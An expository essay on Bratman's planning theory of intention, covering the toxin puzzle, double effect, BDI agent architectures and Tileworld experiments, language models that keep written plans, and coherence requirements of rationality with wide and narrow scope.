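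The first premise rests on the earlier stages. The player wants to hit target 1, tries to, and succeeds through skill, and a simultaneous attempt on another target doesn't change that. To check the fifth premise, suppose that each attempt has one chance in five of succeeding, independently of the other. The player then wins the reward 20 per cent of the time by playing one game and 32 per cent of the time by playing both, even though the machines shut down in the 4 per cent of cases in which both missiles would have hit.

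Each of her hands follows its own target, and she stops trying for target 1 because she sees that she has hit it. This supports the first premise, that she hits target 1 intentionally. Someone might object that she intentionally hits only "one of the two targets", but that description would fit a different case, in which she fired a single shot at two targets close together.

Most objections are to the fourth premise. One is that perhaps only intentions for the future need to be consistent. Bratman replies that the player may have planned the games that morning, and that her intentions don't stop being part of her plan for the day when she sits down to play. Hugh McCann accepts that inconsistent intentions are normally a fault but thinks a good enough reason, such as the reward, can outweigh it. Bratman answers that the reward gives her a reason to try for each target, which she can do without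 intending to hit each. McCann objects that this adds another state that resembles intention, since the player now "endeavours" to hit a target she doesn't intend to hit. Others, including Richard Holton, suggest that she partly intends to hit each, much as someone can partly believe each of two incompatible things.

Bratman's reply to McCann is convincing if we look at what else the player does. Someone who really intended to hit target 1 would treat the matter as settled and stop pursuing anything incompatible with it. But the player keeps trying to hit target 2, which is incompatible with hitting target 1. Her attitude toward target 1 moves her hand as an intention would, but she doesn't plan around it.

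Bratman declines to use a quicker argument against the Simple View. The argument assumes that people can intend only what they believe they will do, in which case the doubtful player would not intend to hit even one target. But a cyclist can intend and plan to stop at a bookshop on the way home without believing that he will, because he knows he often rides past on "automatic pilot".

Bratman still holds that the player intends something, perhaps to try to hit each target. Hitting target 1 is within that intention's "motivational potential", his term for what she can do intentionally in the course of carrying out the intention.

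### Intended effects and expected ones

This gap between what people intend and what they do intentionally is widest for side effects. Suppose a runner intends to run a marathon and knows that it will wear down his shoes, which are a family heirloom. Bratman says that if the runner thinks about this as he runs, he wears them down intentionally. But he doesn't intend to. He looks for a way to reach the track by nine, but he doesn't look for ways to wear down his shoes or adjust his stride to make sure that it happens.

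Bratman's best-known example of the distinction, from his 1987 book, concerns two bomber pilots, and Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces it. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school in order to kill the children there, terrorise the enemy's population and so weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to weaken the enemy by destroying a munitions plant. He knows that the bombing will also destroy the school next door and kill the children. He has worried a great deal about their deaths and has concluded that the military gain outweighs them. Both pilots expect to kill the children, but only Terror Bomber intends to.

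The tests that apply to the runner's shoes also apply here. If the children leave the school before the raid, Terror Bomber has a problem to solve and may try to find out where they went, while Strategic Bomber carries on as before. Terror Bomber must also reject any other operation that would prompt the enemy to evacuate the school, but Strategic Bomber has no such reason to reject it. The two pilots may have the same beliefs about what their bombs will do, so we could not predict from those beliefs alone how each will reason when circumstances change.

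Many people think the distinction also matters morally. According to the principle of double effect, which goes back at least to Thomas Aquinas, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, objects that the example is too underspecified to support this principle, because the two pilots' circumstances and states of mind might differ in other ways that explain the moral difference. Bratman's claim is about psychology and doesn't depend on the principle. He thinks people call foreseen harm "intentional" largely because they hold one another responsible for it. If we inferred from this use of the word that Strategic Bomber intends the deaths, we would wrongly expect him to go looking for the children.

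### When to reconsider

Intentions would be useless for coordination if the agent reconsidered them every few minutes, but it would be dangerous never to reconsider them. Davidson compared an intention to an "interim report" on what seems best given present beliefs, which suggests that the intention has no force once those beliefs change. Bratman thinks this makes intentions too fragile.

An agent sometimes has to reconsider its plans when it learns something new. If the courier learns that the 10:15 is cancelled, it can't rationally go on intending to board it. But it has no need to reconsider if it learns that the customer will pay extra for delivery before noon. Other cases fall in between. Suppose the courier hears, on its way to the ferry, that a fishing boat will also reach the island by noon and costs three pounds less. If it stopped to compare the two, it would rightly choose the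 boat. But it would have to find the skipper, check the landing place and change the arrangements for meeting the customer, which would take time worth more than three pounds. It is therefore reasonable for the courier to keep to the ferry, even though it would reasonably have chosen the boat if it had no plan yet.

Working out whether to reconsider a plan takes time, so people can't do it every time and mostly rely on habit. Bratman therefore judges these habits by how well they serve the agent's rational desires in the long run. A person who reconsiders too readily is also harder to make plans with, because friends will be less willing to cross town for a lunch that may not happen.

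J. J. C. Smart raised a well-known objection to moral theories with this structure. He argued that if we keep promises only because the practice does good, it is "rule-worship" to keep one that obviously does harm. Likewise, it seems irrational for an agent who values a habit only for its results to follow it when the results are plainly bad. Bratman accepts this, so in his theory the agent should follow its habits in unclear cases. When changing course would obviously be worth the trouble, the agent should reconsider, unless it has reason to distrust its own judgement.

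### Temptation

People do have such a reason when they face temptation. A woman who has to drive at six in the morning decides in the afternoon that she will have one drink that evening. After the first drink, a second seems well worth a headache. By morning she will think, as she did in the afternoon, that it isn't. She hasn't learned anything new in the bar, and if she orders another drink, she isn't acting against her preference at that moment. *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control* observes that decision theory suggests people will always give in, which leaves unexplained how they ever resist.

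Philosophers have proposed three policies for such cases. A "sophisticated" planner predicts what she will prefer later and makes only plans that she will then want to carry out, so if she can't trust herself in the bar, she stays at home. A "resolute" planner carries out the plan that was best when she made it, unless something unforeseen happens. Bratman rejects both as general policies and proposes a "no-regret" condition, based on how the planner will feel at the end of the plan about having followed it or abandoned it. By this condition, the woman should stop at one drink because in the morning she will be glad if she did and sorry if she didn't.

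The condition gives her a reason, independent of having decided first, to side with her afternoon self. That reason depends on how long the plan lasts. If her preferences changed again by the following evening, her regret in the morning would be just another passing attitude, and it would be less clear why it should count for more than what she felt in the bar.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes the most disputed case. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If at midnight you intend to drink it the following afternoon, he will pay you a million dollars in the morning. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you are free to change your mind after he pays you.

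Forming the intention to drink is harder than it seems. If you plan to change your mind after forming it, you don't intend to drink. You would gladly suffer a day's illness for a million dollars, but you know at midnight that by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and that drinking can't affect that. The contract also excludes tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, arranging to forget the facts, or paying a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

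Kavka concludes that you probably can't win. He holds that an intention is a disposition to act that is based on reasons for acting, and you have no reason to drink, although you have an excellent reason to intend to drink. Similarly, he argues, an offer of a million dollars would not enable people to believe that the Earth is flat, because belief depends on evidence.

Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, considers another explanation, that perhaps people can't intend to do what they believe they won't do. On this account, ordinary people can't intend to drink the toxin because they know they will have no reason to drink it and so expect that they won't. To separate the two explanations, Mele invents Ted, whom an evil genius always causes to drink any non-lethal toxin nearby. Ted has no reason to drink this one, but he is sure that he will, so he thinks he might as well intend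 to and collect the million. If Ted can do this, a missing reason doesn't by itself prevent an intention.

Ted settles on a time and place to drink the toxin, and he plans to stir it into a milkshake to improve the taste. Bratman treats this kind of reasoning about means as a mark of intention, which is a reason to think that Ted intends to drink and doesn't merely predict that he will. His case therefore counts against Kavka's explanation, though it doesn't show how someone without an evil genius could form the intention.

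David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argue instead that a rational person can form the intention and should then drink. Gauthier holds that it is rational to carry out a commitment if doing so leaves one better off than making no commitment at all. Here it does, because a million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither. McClennen recommends the resolute policy because a person who follows it gets rich in cases like this. He argues that Bratman should agree, since Bratman already justifies habits of sticking to plans by their long-run benefits, including coordination with one's own later self.

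Bratman disagrees. By the afternoon, the choice is between having the money without the illness and having the money with it, and the first is obviously better. On his theory, people should reconsider an intention when the better option is obvious, and here they have no reason to distrust their judgement. The no-regret condition leads to the same conclusion, because a person who drinks the toxin will regret it by evening. The condition therefore distinguishes the toxin case from the case of the second drink, while the resolute policy treats them alike.

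The disagreement is about which outcomes to compare. Gauthier and McClennen compare whole courses of action, and on that basis the person who drinks does better than the person who could never have intended to. Bratman compares the options still open in the afternoon. When van Hees and Roy try to model the puzzle, they find the same tension between requiring actions to match intentions and requiring each choice to maximise the payoff. They also point out that standard decision theory cannot represent the billionaire's offer, because it assigns payoffs to actions and the billionaire pays for an intention.

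Bratman has the better account of what it is rational to do in the afternoon, since the resolute drinker can't name anything that drinking will achieve. But people who reason as he recommends, and know that they do, will not get the million. Howard Sobel thought it mysterious that merely adopting an intention could make an otherwise pointless act rational, and philosophers still dispute whether intentions ever provide reasons of their own. Bratman allows that McClennen's policy may suit someone designing a planning machine, because the designer chooses the policy once, for its overall results, and does not have to find a reason to drink the next afternoon.

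## Programs built from beliefs, desires and intentions

Bratman's case for planning starts from the fact that deliberation takes time, for computers as well as people. Most planning programs of the 1980s were designed on the assumption that nothing would change while they searched for a sequence of actions leading from a fixed starting point to a goal. Decision theorists had methods for weighing options, but they took the list of options as given. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and Pollack outlined a design for an agent that both finds and weighs options, and uses its existing plans to limit how much thinking it has to do.

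Programs built from beliefs, desires and intentions have what computer scientists call a belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. Rao and Georgeff (1995) say that beliefs represent a system's information, desires its motivation, and intentions the results of its deliberation. According to *Planning Agents*, the first implemented BDI architecture was the Procedural Reasoning System, which Georgeff and Lansky described in 1987.

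### The control loop

Bratman and colleagues' design stores beliefs, desires, and intentions, with the intentions grouped into plans. It also has a plan library of recipes for getting things done. The courier's library might describe how to cross by ferry and how to hire a boat, but the courier doesn't intend to do either until it adopts one of these recipes.

In simplified form, such a program repeats six steps:

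1. It updates its beliefs from messages and sensors.
2. It generates options. A "means-end reasoner" proposes ways to fill the gaps in existing plans, and an "opportunity analyser" proposes options that a change in the world has opened up.
3. It filters out options that are incompatible with what it already intends.
4. It weighs the remaining options and adopts one as an intention.
5. It acts.
6. It decides whether to reconsider. A "filter override" looks for rejected options that are important enough to justify reopening an existing plan.

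The steps need not run in strict order. The override runs in parallel with the filter, and the program can leave a gap in a plan until it puts the plan at risk of failing.

The filter has to take much less computation than deliberation, or it would save nothing. It might check only whether two actions overlap in time or would require the agent to be in two places at once. A filter this crude will make mistakes. Bratman and colleagues call it "leaky" if it lets through incompatible options and "clogged" if it blocks compatible ones.

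Which options the filter rejects also depends on how detailed the plans are. Someone who plans to spend all their cash at lunch can't also plan to pay cash for a book, but they can still plan to buy the book, because they could use a credit card.

### The cancelled ferry

Suppose the courier repairs its plan at 9:00 by forming the intention to board the 10:15 ferry. It also intends to collect a signature from a shop near the harbour at 9:50. At 9:40 it receives a message that the ferry company has cancelled the 10:15.

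The program updates its beliefs and drops the intention to board, because it no longer believes it can. It still intends to deliver the parcel by noon, but its plan no longer includes a crossing. The means-end reasoner searches the library and proposes a fishing boat that leaves at 10:30 and a water taxi that leaves at 9:50. Meanwhile, the opportunity analyser notices that a customer in town will pay for an errand between 10:30 and 12:30.

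The filter rejects the errand because it would keep the courier in town past noon, and the water taxi because it leaves while the courier will be in the shop. Only the fishing boat remains, so the courier adopts that option without having to compare it with others, and goes to find the skipper.

The override could still bring back the errand if it contains a rule to reconsider for any job worth more than £100 and the errand pays £150. The courier would then weigh the errand against the delivery, though it might still decide to keep to its plan. A boat that saved £3 would not trigger such a rule, so the courier would spend no time weighing it.

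If no boat could reach the island by noon, the courier would have to give up its intention to deliver the parcel by then. It would have no larger plan to repair, but it would still want the parcel to reach the address. Bratman and colleagues suggest that such a desire can start new deliberation when an opportunity appears, such as an evening sailing. A program that stored only its current plan would have no desire to start that deliberation.

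### When reconsidering pays

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders a plan because of an incompatible option, and bold when it does not. They illustrate both with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie goes to fix a faulty screen and brings a new picture tube, expecting to replace the old one.

| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
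| The contrast is turned off | Yes | It turns up the contrast and saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | It makes a slightly better choice, but the time spent deciding costs more than it gains |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | It replaces the tube as planned, having wasted time |
| There is a spare tube of an inferior kind | No | It loses nothing |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing the two would be easy | No | It misses a worthwhile improvement |
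| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing the two would displace important work | No | It does better than if it had stopped to compare |

In the last case Rosie knowingly uses the worse tube, but Bratman and colleagues say that this is no criticism of the design.

No design can make an agent reconsider its plans only when a change would be worthwhile. The agent would have to know already that the change was worthwhile, and then it could switch without reconsidering. A designer can only choose which mistakes the agent makes less often. Rosie should usually reconsider before using a tube if tubes are expensive, but it should usually fit the one it brought if the available tubes hardly differ.

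### The Tileworld experiments

Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world, the Tileworld, to test such choices. An agent moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and scores points by taking tiles to holes. Objects appear and disappear as it works, so a hole may vanish before the agent gets there.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). Their bold agents carried out a whole plan before reconsidering, and their cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured each agent's effectiveness, its score as a share of the points available. Bold agents did better unless the world changed very fast, because cautious agents spent time rechecking plans that were still good. Cautious agents lost more time this way when planning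 was slower. In very fast worlds, cautious agents did better because they noticed when a hole had gone or a better one had appeared.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld. Tiles and holes now had shapes, and matching them earned extra points. The agent could carry several tiles, but heavier loads used more fuel, and the agent had to refuel at a station. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination, for a total of 7,854. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where one tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit.

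More committed agents tended to score higher, up to a point after which more commitment made no difference. The table compares the most and least committed agents at some of the rates of change. A higher t value is stronger evidence that the most committed agent was better, but it does not measure how much better it was.

| Rate of change | t value | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.12 | Not significant |
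| 5 | 3.15 | p < 0.0025 |
| 10 | 5.73 | p < 0.0005 |
| 20 | 7.00 | p < 0.0005 |
| 40 | 3.16 | p < 0.0005 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.71 | Not significant |

In the slowest world, scores varied too much from trial to trial to show any difference between the agents. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything. The committed agent's lead was also largest at moderate rates of change. Pollack attributes this to two opposing effects. As the world speeds up, the agent has more options to consider and less time to respond to them, so it benefits more from ignoring some of them. But it also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so each missed opportunity does more harm.

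Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack found no rate of change in the world at which the least committed agent did better. The two sets of experiments used different worlds and different versions of filtering, so they don't show which of these explains the conflicting results. Both support Bratman's claim that limited agents can gain from sticking to plans, at least in a simple world where success is measured in points, but they don't establish how committed a designer should make a real courier.

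### Intention as a persistent goal

Other researchers wanted to state exactly what a program must do to count as having intentions. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, tried to define intention in terms of belief, choice and time. They began with a persistent goal, which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, write as follows:

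P-GOAL(x, p) ≡ CHOOSE(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER p))

Here x is an agent and p is a state of affairs. LATER p means that p is false now but will become true, and □¬p means that p will never be true. In words, the agent has chosen that p should come about and believes that it hasn't yet. It will not give up this choice before it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

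An intention to do an action a is a persistent goal of a particular kind:

INTEND(x, a) ≡ P-GOAL(x, DONE(x, BEL(x, HAPPENS a)?; a))

This means that the agent is committed to having done a immediately after believing that it was about to do a. The belief requirement excludes accidents. If the courier boards the 10:15 by mistake, thinking it is another ferry, it does not fulfil its intention to board the 10:15.

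An agent that gives up a goal only on these terms is fanatical, and would keep trying to deliver a parcel that the customer no longer wanted. Cohen and Levesque therefore also allowed intentions that depend on other beliefs and intentions. The courier can make its intention to board depend on its intention to deliver by noon, then drop both when the customer cancels the order.

Singh, in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, objected that a theory of commitment should explain how it is rational for limited agents, and that this one does not. Creel and colleagues discuss three further objections from Singh and offer repairs:

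- Under the theory's assumptions, an intention can come true without the agent doing anything about it. An agent might adopt an unlikely goal, never come to believe it impossible, and be reliable enough that it never wrongly believes it has succeeded. The theory assumes that no agent persists for ever, so the goal must come about. Creel and colleagues add the assumption that agents do not put off acting for ever.
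- An agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because a persistent goal requires it to believe that it has not yet done the thing. Creel and colleagues reply that each action aims at a different result. A lumberjack who swings an axe twice intends a deeper cut the second time.
- An agent can't pursue two intentions at once unless it knows in advance how to fit together all the steps of both. Creel and colleagues therefore define a weaker intention for the future, which requires commitment to a result but not a complete plan.

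The third repair brings the logic closer to Bratman's partial plans.

### The dentist

Cohen and Levesque wanted their theory to distinguish what an agent intends from what it merely expects. In their example, a patient intends to have a tooth out and is sure that it will hurt. She should not count as intending the pain, just as Bratman's runner does not intend to wear down his shoes. Expecting the pain still gives her a good reason to bring a painkiller.

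The difficulty comes from how these logics represent attitudes. An agent believes whatever is true in every possible world that fits its information, and chooses whatever is true in every world it has selected. Cohen and Levesque treat each world as a single timeline and require the agent to select only worlds it believes possible, so that it can't choose what it believes impossible. But if the patient is certain that extraction hurts, every world she can select in which the tooth comes out also contains pain. If she chooses the extraction, she therefore also chooses the pain, in the logic's sense.

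Their solution relies on persistence. If she later learns of an anaesthetic that prevents the pain, she will stop choosing pain, even though she hasn't suffered it and doesn't think it impossible. The pain was therefore never a persistent goal, so she never intended it. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, reply that this fails for a patient who will always believe that extraction hurts. She never has a reason to drop the goal, so under the theory she still intends the pain.

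### Worlds that branch

Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a basic attitude, like belief and desire, and do not define it in terms of other attitudes. They also let each world branch into many possible futures. The branches within a world represent what the agent can choose, and the different worlds represent what it doesn't know. If the courier doesn't know whether the coast road is open, it has one belief world in which the road is open and one in which it is closed. Each contains a branch for trying the coast road and another for going inland.

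The logic has three sets of worlds, for beliefs, goals and intentions. Goals are desires that the agent has chosen to pursue. Unlike desires in general, they must be consistent with one another, and the agent must believe that it can achieve them. Each belief world must contain a goal world, which has only the branches the agent wants, and each goal world must contain an intention world, which has only the branches the agent commits to.

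Rao and Georgeff deal with the dentist example by also allowing goal worlds that match no belief world. One of the patient's goal worlds may contain treatment without pain. A goal must be true in all her goal worlds, so pain is not one of her goals, even if she is certain that she will feel it. This result is right, but it is odd to reach it by adding a world that the patient thinks impossible. On Bratman's account, she doesn't intend the pain because she doesn't look for ways to suffer it, and the arrangement of worlds doesn't represent that.

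### Three kinds of commitment

Rao and Georgeff then ask how long an agent should keep an intention. Let I stand for the intention that φ will eventually be true on every future path, where φ might be "the parcel is at the address". "Inevitable" means true on every future path, "optional" means true on at least one, and ◇φ means that φ is eventually true. U means "until", but also covers the case where the agent keeps the intention forever.

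- **Blind commitment:** I → inevitable(I U BEL(φ)). The agent keeps the intention until it believes that it has succeeded.
- **Single-minded commitment:** I → inevitable(I U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ))). The agent may also drop the intention when it no longer believes that success is possible.
- **Open-minded commitment:** I → inevitable(I U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ))). The agent may also drop the intention when success is no longer one of its goals.

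If the island's harbour closes for good and there is no other way ashore, a blindly committed courier will still intend to deliver the parcel, while a single-minded courier can give up. If the harbour stays open but the customer cancels the order, the single-minded courier must still deliver, because delivery is still possible. An open-minded courier can stop in either case, since it can't have a goal it believes is out of reach.

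Rao and Georgeff also describe an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means, a combination that would suit many programs. Such a courier can abandon a delivery but will not keep comparing boats once it has chosen one.

Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded, and that it will succeed if its beliefs are true. The proof is less impressive than the result, because it assumes that no agent keeps an intention for ever, and a blindly committed agent can give one up only by believing that it has succeeded. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't depend on the agent acting on its intentions, which is much like Singh's first complaint about Cohen and Levesque. They also prove a more useful theorem, that a single-minded agent will come to believe that it has succeeded if it does only what it intends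 and keeps its beliefs about where its actions lead.

### Agents that know too much

In these logics, the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, a problem philosophers call logical omniscience. Given a road map and a list of fifty addresses, the courier would already know the shortest route that visits them all. In Rao and Georgeff's system, the agent also intends every logical truth, including that the parcel will either arrive or not.

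This is a serious problem for a theory inspired by Bratman, since he argued that agents need plans because their reasoning is limited. Rao and Georgeff suggest a weaker logic, in which beliefs, goals and intentions no longer extend automatically to all their consequences. That removes part of the problem, but they keep the standard logic in their own paper. One can also defend the logics as standards for judging a program rather than as descriptions of how it reasons. An engineer can then check whether a courier ever gives up on a delivery it could still make, without assuming that it knows every theorem.

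The logics also differ a good deal from the programs that people run. Most of these programs choose from a library of plans that programmers wrote in advance, and do not look far ahead or prove anything about possible worlds. AgentSpeak, one of the best-known BDI programming languages, represents a goal as an event that triggers a plan. In its basic form, it does not make a program try another plan if the first one fails, although commitment to a goal seems to require this. A later language, CAN, added this behaviour and a way to state what a goal is meant to achieve. Such changes bring programs closer to the theory, but the programmer still has to decide when the courier should reconsider.

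### Rules for changing one's mind

Rao and Georgeff's three strategies specify when an agent may drop an intention, but not what it should intend instead. Logicians had been studying the corresponding question for beliefs since the 1980s, using postulates, which are conditions that any reasonable revision must meet. *Postulates for revising BDI structures* (Grant, Kraus and colleagues, 2010) extends this approach to desires and intentions.

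They represent an intention as a recipe, an action paired with the result it is meant to achieve. They give each set of desires a value and each set of actions a cost. The benefit of a set of intentions I is then

ben(I) = v(goals(I)) − c(actions(I))

where v is the value of the desires that the intended results would satisfy and c is the cost of the intended actions. A rational agent must meet five conditions. Its beliefs are consistent, it believes that it can carry out each action it intends, and its intended results are compatible with one another. It doesn't aim at anything that it believes is already true. And no other set of intentions that meets these conditions would bring a greater benefit.

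In one example, a man in Paris wants to visit a colleague in London, eat a good meal and not be hungry. If he takes a taxi to the airport, he will arrive early enough to eat there. The taxi and the meal together cost 90 and the flight costs 500. Satisfying all three desires is worth 1,100, so the benefit is 1,100 − 590 = 510. If he goes by bus and takes food with him, he misses the good meal. His satisfied desires are then worth 1,035 and his costs are 540, for a benefit of 495, so he should take the taxi.

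Then the colleague calls to say that she has left London. The man drops the trip and the lunch at the airport, but he is still hungry. By the same figures, eating at home has a net benefit of 35 − 20 = 15, while taking the taxi to the airport just for lunch has a net benefit of 70 − 90 = −20. He should eat at home or buy takeout, which costs the same.

Grant and colleagues say that when several sets of intentions are equally good, the agent should choose the one closest to its old intentions. This takes less effort, and both the agent and anyone working with it will already know most of the plan. If the fishing boat and another boat offered the courier equal benefits, it should take the one that leaves from the harbour it is already driving to.

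This gives plans much less stability than Bratman wanted. Old intentions matter only in a tie, so a saving of three pounds would make the courier change boats. One could add the trouble of changing plans to the costs, but the courier would still have to find the best set of intentions before it knew whether to keep its own, which is the work that plans were supposed to save. The postulates describe a good result of revision, but a limited agent still needs something like the filter override to decide when to revise.

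### Language models and written plans

The basic BDI design has no way to learn from experience, and its plans are only as good as the library that programmers give it. Developers in 2025 and 2026 can use machine learning to address both limitations. A model trained on past crossings can estimate how likely a ferry is to sail. Another can adjust the filter override. Bratman and colleagues had already suggested that an agent might make its override less sensitive if it was spending time on fruitless deliberation, and more sensitive if it was missing too many opportunities.

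A BDI program can stay in control and use a language model for particular steps. The model might turn "sorry, no sailings before lunch" into an update to the courier's beliefs, or suggest a crossing that is not in the plan library. The program still checks each suggestion against its intentions, which protects existing plans from incompatible suggestions, but it will go wrong if the model misreads the message.

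In the other arrangement, the language model runs the loop. It writes a plan into a file, reads the file before each step, chooses an action and revises the plan when something changes. The file may closely resemble a BDI program's list of intentions, but it need not work like one. The designer of a BDI program has connected the stored intentions to the filter and to the part that acts. The language model receives its plan as one more piece of text in its input, and may follow it, ignore it or lose track of it.

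An experimenter can test whether a written plan guides a program's actions by editing the file that contains it. Suppose the file says "take the fishing boat at 10:30", and the experimenter changes this to another boat that would also arrive by noon. If the program then goes to the other boat, the written plan is guiding what it does. If it still goes to the fishing boat, the text may only have described a choice the model made in some other way. Even a program that follows the edited line may not treat it as an intention, because it might just obey the latest instruction it reads. The experimenter should also check whether the plan leads the program to work out how to reach the boat, turn down an errand that conflicts with the trip, and look for another crossing if the boat breaks down.

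A written plan that does all this plays the role Bratman gave to intentions, whether or not the program has a mind. If the plan does only some of this, the surrounding software can supply the rest, for example by blocking any booking that overlaps with the plan until the model has explicitly revised the plan. The intention would then belong to the whole system.

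## What coherence requires of an agent's attitudes and actions

A program built from beliefs, desires and intentions rejects any option that conflicts with its existing intentions, a rule its designers chose because it saves time. Philosophers count the same rule among the requirements of rationality, along with others about beliefs, means and ends, and what one ought to do.

### Structural and substantive rationality

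A person is structurally rational if their attitudes do not conflict with one another, whatever those attitudes are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives an example of structural irrationality in which a man believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. Anyone can see that these beliefs conflict without checking whether they are true.

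Substantive rationality means responding correctly to the reasons one has. Someone who bets their life savings on a horse probably fails to do that, but their attitudes may still fit together. They may want to be rich, believe the horse will win, and intend to bet on it.

Coherence in this sense is usually just the absence of conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Structural Rationality*, attitudes do not normally have to support one another to be coherent. For example, a woman's beliefs about snails can be coherent with her beliefs about ferries even if the two are unrelated.

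Judging whether someone is coherent takes less information than judging whether they are responding well to reasons. If Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate but that income tax is legitimate, a left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist can agree that he is incoherent while disagreeing about which belief he should drop. They don't need to know what evidence he has. A combination of attitudes can also be foolish without being incoherent. An example is intending both to go to a job interview tomorrow and to wear swimming shorts all day, because one has to know something about interviews to see why this is foolish.

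Philosophers drew the distinction partly to resist an argument about reasons. Suppose Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes this would take a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. Jo is irrational in some way. If all irrationality were a failure to respond to reasons, Jo would seem to have a strong reason to use the cleaver, just because Jo intends to kill Jay this way. Stephen Darwall, who used a similar example in 1983, replied that Jo's attitudes fail to cohere and that nothing follows about what Jo has reason to do.

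Broome (2021), in *Rationality versus normativity*, goes further and rejects the term "substantive rationality", because he thinks "rational" does not mean responding correctly to reasons. His *Rationality* describes a hotel guest who has no idea that the building is on fire. The guest has an excellent reason to jump out of the window, but it would be odd to call an intention to jump rational in any sense. Defenders of the term reply that only reasons available from a person's evidence count, so the guest may rationally stay in bed. The dispute is partly about terminology, since both sides accept that people can have coherent attitudes without good reasons for them.

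### The main requirements

Fullhart and Martinez (2023), in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, word the first four requirements below in much this way, as bans on combinations of attitudes. The last is a simplified version of one that Broome defends. X and Y stand for actions, and p for any proposition. An agent must not:

- believe p and also believe not-p (consistency of belief);
- intend X, intend Y, and believe that it will not or cannot do both (consistency of intention);
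- intend X and believe that it will not or cannot do X (consistency of intention with belief);
- intend X, believe that it will not or cannot do X unless it now intends Y, and not intend Y (means-end coherence);
- believe that it ought to do X and not intend X (enkrasia, the opposite of akrasia).

To keep their intentions consistent with their beliefs, agents must not believe that they will fail to do what they intend, but they need not believe that they will succeed. Bratman's cyclist, who intends to stop at a bookshop but is not sure that he will remember, is therefore coherent.

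Means-end coherence covers only means that depend on the agent's own intention. Someone who intends to photograph the harbour at sunrise need not intend the sun to rise. Broome puts a similar limit on enkrasia. A man who believes he ought to be asleep by eleven need not intend to be if he also believes that intending it will make no difference.

At nine o'clock the courier violates only means-end coherence. Its beliefs don't contradict each other, it intends nothing that conflicts with delivering by noon, and it has no opinion about what it ought to do. It also doesn't yet believe it will fail. If it realised it wasn't going to board the ferry, it would probably conclude that it would fail, and its intention would then be directly inconsistent with its beliefs.

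The word "now" in means-end coherence makes this verdict depend on timing. If the courier believes that it can just as well decide at 9:45, its plan is only incomplete. Fullhart and Martinez argue that the requirement has to mention the present for this reason. Suppose, then, that bookings for the 10:15 close at five past nine and that the courier knows this. Let E mean that it intends to deliver by noon, N that it believes it must now intend to board in order to do so, and M that it intends to board. The requirement is

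not (E and N and not M)

The courier can comply by deciding to board (which makes M true), giving up its noon goal (which makes E false), or revising its belief (which makes N false). All three changes satisfy the formula equally well.

### Wide and narrow scope

Not everyone accepts that the requirements should leave this choice open. Take Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to end all human life, but who does not intend to. Let B stand for her belief and I for the intention that she lacks, and let R(…) mean that rationality requires whatever is in the brackets. The narrow-scope version of enkrasia is

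B → R(I)

If Ava has the belief, rationality requires her to form the intention. The wide-scope version is

R(B → I)

In the wide-scope version, rationality requires only that if she has the belief, she also has the intention. The arrow rules out only the case where B is true and I is false, that is, where she has the belief without the intention.

Ava can satisfy the wide-scope requirement by forming the intention or by dropping the belief. Defenders of wide scope, including Broome, consider this symmetry an advantage, because giving up her terrible belief would hardly be irrational. Their opponents, including Niko Kolodny and Mark Schroeder, deny that the two responses are symmetrical. Someone who believes that she ought to apologise can sensibly form the intention to apologise because of that belief, but she can't sensibly conclude that she needn't apologise just because she doesn't intend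 to.

Wide-scope theorists can accept this last point. Many of them hold that separate rules govern which attitudes a person may base on which others. Under such rules, the courier may not drop its belief about the ferry merely because it doesn't feel like boarding.

The two versions also differ in what follows from them. From B → R(I) and B, we can infer R(I), so if the narrow-scope version is true, rationality requires Ava to intend to end human life. From R(B → I) and B, we cannot infer R(I) without a further principle:

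If p is true and R(p → q), then R(q).

Most philosophers reject this principle, and a simple case suggests why. Suppose a club requires that anyone who wears a hat at dinner also wears a tie. It does not follow that a man in a hat has to put on a tie, because he can take off the hat.

Defenders of wide scope think the narrow-scope view is seriously flawed because it lets us detach such a conclusion about Ava. But the conclusion concerns what is rational, not what Ava has any reason to do, so it is unacceptable only if people always have reason to be rational. Kolodny therefore keeps the narrow-scope view and denies that they always do.

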